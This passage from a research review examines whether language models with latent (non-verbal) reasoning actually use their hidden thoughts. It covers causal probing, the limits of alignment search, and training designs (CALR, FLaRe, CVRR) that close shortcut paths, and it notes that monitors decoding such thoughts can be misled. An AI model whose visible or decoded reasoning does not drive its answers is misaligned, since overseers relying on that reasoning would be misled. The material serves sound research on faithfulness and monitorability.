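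The low completeness may come partly from the measurement. Every English subject is singular or plural, so the probes had never been given a state without grammatical number. Canby and colleagues suggest that this is why the probes gave poor results on erased states. A probe may then give a confident output because the erased state is unfamiliar, rather than because the state still contains the number. If so, erasure has the same weakness as setting a latent thought to zero.

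The more reliable edits also tended to have more effect on BERT's behaviour. AlterRep reduced BERT's accuracy at choosing the verb from 98.6% to almost zero. This does not establish that BERT works out whether the subject is singular or plural and then uses that to choose the verb, because the edit came in the last layer, just before BERT chose the word. At that point, "the subject is plural" may be hard to distinguish from "write the plural verb".

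These scores cover one model, one task and two properties. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies similar scores to Llama 3 8B Instruct and a much smaller model, Pythia-70M. Its method, HDMI, has perfect completeness and is more reliable than AlterRep, FGSM and PGD on all but one set of tests.

For a latent thought, a researcher could score a swap from 8 to 9 in the same way, by checking that a separate probe now returns 9 and that probes for the multiplier and other stored values are unchanged. It is harder to separate the 8 from the 3 and the 5 that produce it. A subtotal cannot vary while both of its addends stay fixed, so no set of problems makes the three values fully independent. A probe for the subtotal may therefore be detecting the addends, and an edit that passes the check may have changed the addends instead of the subtotal.

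### Alignment maps that do the work themselves

Distributed alignment search rotates a hidden state before swapping part of it. Some values may not lie along straight directions, so researchers might want a more flexible map from the hidden state to the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without any limit on the map, the test becomes empty. Any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves the task, provided that:

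- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- every layer gives different inputs different hidden states;
- every layer has some state that leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough units and layers to arrange the algorithm's variables in order.

Suppose a researcher wants to show that a network works like CHAIN, which uses its stored 8, but the network works like FORK, which never does. The network's hidden state differs for every prompt, so a flexible map can identify the prompt from the state, and from that the subtotal and the multiplier. When the researcher swaps the 8 for a 9, the map can do the multiplication itself and return a hidden state that makes the network output 18. The network would then pass the test without using the stored subtotal.

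Sutter and colleagues then showed that such maps can be learned. They tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the same task about Mary and John. With a nonlinear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. For the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map fitted the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. A linear map's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy on the task.

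Hewitt and Liang found the same difficulty with probes, and similar controls help. The researcher can run the search on a copy of the model with random weights, and count only the accuracy the trained model adds. She can also test the map on new values. Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names, and it failed when they tested it on another. For arithmetic, the researcher could train the map on some subtotals and test it on others. A map that had memorised how to produce each answer should fail this test, while one that captures how the model stores numbers should have a better chance.

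Restricting the map to linear functions also prevents the trivial result, but then a failed search may only mean that the model stores the value nonlinearly. Even a linear map sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself, so it too may have learned part of the task. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps in their experiments but admit they can't justify this formally.

### Several explanations that pass the same tests

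Even with a restricted map, a successful test may not rule out other explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) chose networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. One network computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute this from simpler operations in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. It could also check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first.

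The network had two hidden layers of three units each. Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, parts of the network that give the right output when the rest is missing. They found 85 that worked perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where swapping each intermediate value had exactly the predicted effect. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, 159 in total.

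The problem grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but rarely to one. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't identify a single one either, because many were equally or almost equally simple.

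XOR may exaggerate how hard it is to single out the right explanation for arithmetic. Its output is either true or false, so a wrong explanation often predicts the right output by luck. Far fewer wrong explanations will correctly predict 27 after one swap and 26 after another. But real language models contain vastly more places to look, and nobody can list all the candidates. In a network larger than the XOR one, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone.

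Méloux and colleagues discuss whether it matters that incompatible explanations can fit the same model. Several explanations may be equally useful to someone who only wants to predict or control the model, and Wu and colleagues defended distributed alignment search partly on such grounds. But two incompatible explanations leave open whether the model reached 24 through the 8. Méloux and colleagues suggest testing each explanation in several ways and applying stricter criteria, such as requiring it to account for all of the network's states and to justify causally whatever it leaves out. They doubt, however, that a unique explanation is always achievable.

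A narrower claim can hold even if we don't know which account of the full calculation is right. For example, an experiment could show that replacing 16 with 20 makes CODI answer 28 far more often than a random edit does.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) places interpretability methods on the "causal ladder", which ranks questions by whether they concern association, intervention or counterfactuals. It also includes a pilot study on matching the wording of claims to the strength of the evidence.

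Decoding a latent thought is on the lowest rung of the ladder of causation because it shows that the state and the value are correlated. Ablation and patching are on the second rung and support claims about how that particular edit affects the answers on average. The third rung concerns a single case, such as whether the model would still have answered 24 on this problem if the thought had held a 9. We can test this by running the same problem again with a 9 in the thought.

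But none of these results alone shows how the model reaches 24 when no one intervenes. In the copying network, the diagonal patch changes the output to the source's value at every input, even though the network never uses the diagonal. To infer the model's normal calculation from the effect of an edit, a researcher also needs evidence that the edit produced a state much like the model's own and acted through a pathway that is active in ordinary runs.

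## Training models so that the answer depends on latent thoughts

Coconut and CODI can still attend to the question when they answer, so they may not need their latent thoughts. Several groups have tried to prevent this by changing how they train such models.

### Why ordinary training allows a bypass

In *CALR*, Wei and colleagues write the objective behind many latent reasoning models in a general form:

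*L* = −log *p*(answer | question, thoughts) + λ *L*(content of thoughts)

The first term rewards the right answer. The second, which some methods leave out, rewards thoughts that match the written solution in some way. FORK, the program that stores an 8 but never reads it, can satisfy the first term by computing the answer from the question and the second by storing the correct subtotal. Neither term requires the answer to depend on the subtotal.

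The thoughts also add no information to the question, because the model computes them from it. They can help only by giving the model more steps of computation. We therefore expect training to make an answer depend on the thoughts mainly when it is hard to learn to answer directly from the question. This fits the evidence that models bypass their thoughts on ProsQA but use them more in arithmetic.

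### Supervising every thought

One remedy is to give each latent thought its own training target. Cui and colleagues compared two methods that do this, SIM-CoT and CoLaR, with Coconut and CODI, which don't. In SIM-CoT, each thought's target is a written step. CoLaR averages the vectors for every few tokens of the written solution (five in these experiments) and trains the model to produce the averages.

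They first made the models answer without any latent steps. On GSM8k, CODI on Llama still got about 30% right, while CoLaR fell to nearly zero. On ProsQA, CoLaR fell to about 50%, which is chance level, but the other three methods hardly changed. They then added random noise, roughly a hundred times as long as the thought, just before the answer. Coconut on Llama still got about 20% on GSM8k, down from 34%, and again only CoLaR lost much accuracy on ProsQA.

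Cui and colleagues conclude that stronger supervision reduces shortcuts but also makes the thoughts keep fewer alternatives open. But SIM-CoT also supervises every thought, and it bypassed them on ProsQA as readily as CODI did, so the evidence that supervision reduces shortcuts comes largely from CoLaR. Some of CoLaR's losses may also come from the unfamiliar format, since models trained to answer immediately score well above zero on GSM8k.

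Other researchers favour detailed supervision too. *MUX* (2026) gives each latent token its own target and cites shortcuts as a weakness of methods that supervise only the outcome. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) argues that training on outcomes alone makes latent reasoning collapse, and that predicting the remaining written steps helps keep information from fading along the sequence. But such targets determine only what the thoughts contain, and the answer may still not depend on those thoughts. In DLR, for example, the readable codes have almost no effect on the answers.

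### Removing the direct path

A more direct remedy is to block the answer's direct access to the prompt. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) compares two latent models trained from scratch on a graph task. One can still use the prompt while it answers, whereas the other processes its latent states again as if they were a new prompt and answers from them alone. *Retrieve, Integrate, and Synthesize* (2026) makes the change gradually in a model that reasons about images, by hiding the image and the question from the answer with a probability that changes during training.

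Park, Jung and Kang (2026), in *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary*, block only the later layers' direct access to the image. Their model, CVRR, is based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which answers questions about images. CVRR processes the image and the question together through 21 layers, then uses one trained layer, which can attend to the image, to update the hidden states at the question's positions three more times. It then discards everything else computed from the image. The later layers can still use the text of the question, but they get information about the image only through the final updated states.

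CVRR got 81.2% on V\*, a set of 191 questions about high-resolution images. Accuracy fell to 14.0% when Park and colleagues inserted the final states from another example, and to 35.6% when they inserted random vectors of the usual size. On pairs of images that share a question but have different answers, swapping the final states within each pair lowered accuracy from 73.3% to 26.7%.

These two figures add up to 100%, as expected from this design if each question has two options. The final states are the only route from the image to the answer, so swapping them makes the model answer as if it had received the other image. The test confirms that the bypass is closed, but any model with this design would pass, whatever its latent steps compute.

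Park and colleagues varied the number of trained updates to find out what they contribute. With no updates, the model got 75.4% on V\* and answered both questions correctly for 22.7% of the image pairs in the MMVP benchmark. One update raised these figures to 78.5% and 50.7%, and all three raised them to 81.2% and 52.7%. Most of the gain on MMVP came from the first update. Some of it may reflect the training itself, since the version without updates has no trained parameters.

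The updates use the image. Pairing question states from one image with visual states from another shifted the answer towards the image that the visual states came from. Blocking attention to the visual states almost removed this effect.

### Answering without the question

In arithmetic, the numbers are in the question itself, so hiding the question is the equivalent of hiding the image. Wei and colleagues do this in CALR, which they proposed to fix both DLR's bypass and the opposite problem in Render-of-Thought, where the answer depends on the presence of latent thoughts but not on their content.

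They first turn written solutions into images and compress each image into 32 vectors. A "reader", made from the base model and a small adapter, learns to recover the answer and the solution from these vectors without the question. The researchers then freeze the reader and train the model to generate 32 vectors from the question:

*L* = −log *p*(answer | thoughts) − η log *p*(solution | thoughts) − λ log *q*(solution | thoughts)

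*p* is the frozen reader and *q* is a frozen decoder that recognises text in images. The question no longer appears in the answer term, so the model can reduce the loss only by producing more useful thoughts. It first learns to generate all 32 vectors together, then in four blocks of eight, each building on the earlier ones. In the second phase, the researchers hide the question from the later blocks half the time.

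In the final version, the same model generates the thoughts and the answer, and it can attend to the question while answering. During training, the researchers always hide the question from the answering stage in the first pass over the data, then hide it less often. On 300 GSM8k problems, this version got 64.3% right. With thoughts from another problem, it got 1.4% right, although the correct question was still available. With its own thoughts but no question at the answering stage, it got 61.9% right.

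The text decoded from CALR's thoughts contained 74% of the arithmetic steps in the reference solution, compared with 7% of those in another problem's solution. CALR's thoughts are therefore both readable and necessary for the answer.

### The twin test on thoughts with a decoder

FLaRe, the flow-matching model by Ouali and colleagues, answers from both the question and eight vectors that serve as its latent thoughts. An encoder compresses the equations of a written solution into these vectors, and a decoder learns to reconstruct the equations from the vectors alone. The main model learns to turn random noise into such a set of vectors for a given question. During training, it learns to answer from its own imperfect vectors and from slightly noisy versions of the encoder's.

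In the twin test, a model answers one question with the latent thoughts from a nearly identical one, its twin, and a researcher checks whether the model gives the twin's answer. With FLaRe's decoder, the researcher can also check whether the inserted thought decodes to the twin's values. Editing the question only provides the replacement thought. The test intervenes on the latent thought, but it replaces the whole thought rather than one value in it.

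Over all 824 pairs, FLaRe followed the twin only somewhat more often than CODI did. Many failures occurred because the model could not solve the twin in the first place. The next table therefore starts with the pairs on which a model normally answers both questions correctly. The other columns cover pairs in which the edit changes an intermediate value:

| Model | Answer follows the twin, both questions normally right | Decoded thought shows the twin's values | Answer follows the twin | Both |
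|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 99.9% | – | – | – |
| CODI | 68.4% | 24.8% | 40.3% | 16.1% |
| PCCoT | 62.3% | 32.7% | 34.9% | 13.5% |
| Coconut | 19.2% | 44.7% | 8.9% | 6.4% |
| FLaRe, first stage | 91.4% | 81.0% | 44.1% | 40.5% |
| FLaRe, second stage | 76.1% | 81.5% | 44.1% | 41.8% |

When FLaRe's answer followed the twin, its decoded thought showed the twin's values more than 90% of the time, compared with about 40% for CODI. But someone monitoring the model needs to know how often the answer follows the twin when the decoded thought shows the twin's values. That rate, the last column divided by the second, is about 50% for FLaRe, 65% for CODI and 14% for Coconut.

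Ouali and colleagues explain that FLaRe's thoughts often contain a correct intermediate value and then go wrong at a later step. The answer may then match the faulty trace, but the test still counts it as a failure. Comparing each answer with the last number in the decoded trace, even when that number is wrong, would better measure their agreement.

After the first stage, FLaRe got 55.3% on GSM8k with its own thoughts, 40.6% with none, and 5.9% with thoughts from another question. Like BACKUP, it mostly relies on a thought when it has one but can still often answer correctly without one.

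The second stage of training seems to have weakened this reliance. In that stage, the model generates thoughts for new questions, and the researchers keep those that decode to the correct answer as training targets. They also train the whole process to produce the right answer, with the question visible. Accuracy rose to 59.1%, but accuracy with another question's thoughts also rose, to 21.6%, and the model followed the twin less often when it could solve both questions. We would expect this from the general objective, which rewards correct answers whether the model gets them from the thoughts or directly from the question.

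### The cost in accuracy

Latent reasoning still loses accuracy compared with written steps, especially on GSM-Hard, which puts much larger numbers into the GSM8k problems:

| Model and test | Answers at once | Latent thoughts | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALR, Qwen3-VL-4B, GSM8k | 26.2% | 63.8% | 81.2% |
| CALR, Qwen3-VL-4B, GSM-Hard | 9.5% | 16.8% | 53.4% |
| FLaRe, Llama 3.2 1B, GSM8k | 35.0% | 59.1% | 62.5% |
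| FLaRe, Llama 3.2 3B, GSM8k | 39.2% | 65.2% | 72.4% |

Forcing the answer to depend on the thoughts doesn't seem to cause this loss. In an early version of CALR that generated all its thoughts at once, the frozen reader's supervision raised accuracy from 39.7% to 46.8%, and also hiding the question from the answering stage during training raised it to 52.2%. A version of the finished method that always answers without the question got 62.1%, only 1.7 points below the version that can use it.

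CVRR also did slightly better on all four benchmarks than a control model trained on the same data with the direct path intact. On one of them, MME-RealWorld-Lite, both models scored below the original Qwen model, CVRR by 4.1 points and the control by 6.1. Closing the direct path can still reduce accuracy in other designs. When Park and colleagues retrained six existing latent models under the same restriction, none exceeded 39.8% on V\*, close to the 37.2% that CVRR reached without any visual information.

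FLaRe also has a speed trade-off. With two noise-removal steps, it reaches 57.4% in about a quarter of the time written reasoning takes. But Ouali and colleagues ran the twin test with 20 steps, which makes FLaRe slower than written reasoning.

### Why dependence is not yet faithful reasoning

Aswal and colleagues object that making a model depend more on its latent thoughts does not by itself show that the thoughts carry out faithful reasoning. Suppose a model computes 24 while it processes the question. It stores the 24 in its thoughts, and also stores an 8 and a 16 because training rewards a readable solution. The answering stage then copies the 24. This model would fail without its thoughts, and the thoughts would decode perfectly. It would also pass the twin test, because the twin's thought would contain 27. Yet the 8 and the 16 would not contribute to the answer.

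CALR and FLaRe both leave room for this, since, unlike CODI, they learn from written solutions that normally end with the answer.

A researcher could use FLaRe's encoder to test whether the model is copying the answer. They would encode the equations 3 + 5 = 9 and 9 × 2 = 18, leave out the last equation, and insert the result into a run on the original question. An answer of 27 would mean that the model had combined the 9 and the 18, since there would be no 27 to copy. A failure would be hard to interpret, however, because the model has not learned to answer from incomplete solutions.

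Wei and colleagues ran a more demanding test on CALR, replacing one intermediate state and letting the model recompute what follows. For the team problem, the replacement could come from a problem in which a team of 2 recruits 2 people, and then each member recruits 5 more. The first value is now 4, but the answer is still 4 + 20 = 24. If the model uses this 4 when solving the original problem, it should calculate 4 × 2 = 8 and then 4 + 8 = 12, which it cannot get by copying either problem's answer.

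The researchers replaced the second block of thoughts only in the input to the later blocks, then regenerated the third and fourth blocks with the original question still visible. The reader received the original first two blocks and the regenerated last two. It gave the predicted answer in 75.0% of cases on one set of 120 problems and 80.0% on another. When the researchers instead replaced the second block only in the reader's input and kept the later blocks unchanged, the reader gave the predicted answer in 0.8% of cases on both sets. The replacement block therefore affected the answer through the later thoughts.

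As a control, they inserted blocks from problems with the same first value but a different answer. The model then gave the original answer 87.5% and 82.5% of the time, as often as when they reinserted the original block. This makes it unlikely that the effect came from something else in the block. It also means the predicted answers appeared almost as often as correct answers normally do on these problems.

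This is strong evidence that CALR uses the first intermediate value to compute what follows, but the test does not cover the later links in the same way. The reader may still copy a finished answer from the last blocks. Wei and colleagues do not report decoding those blocks after the swap to check whether the 16 had become an 8.
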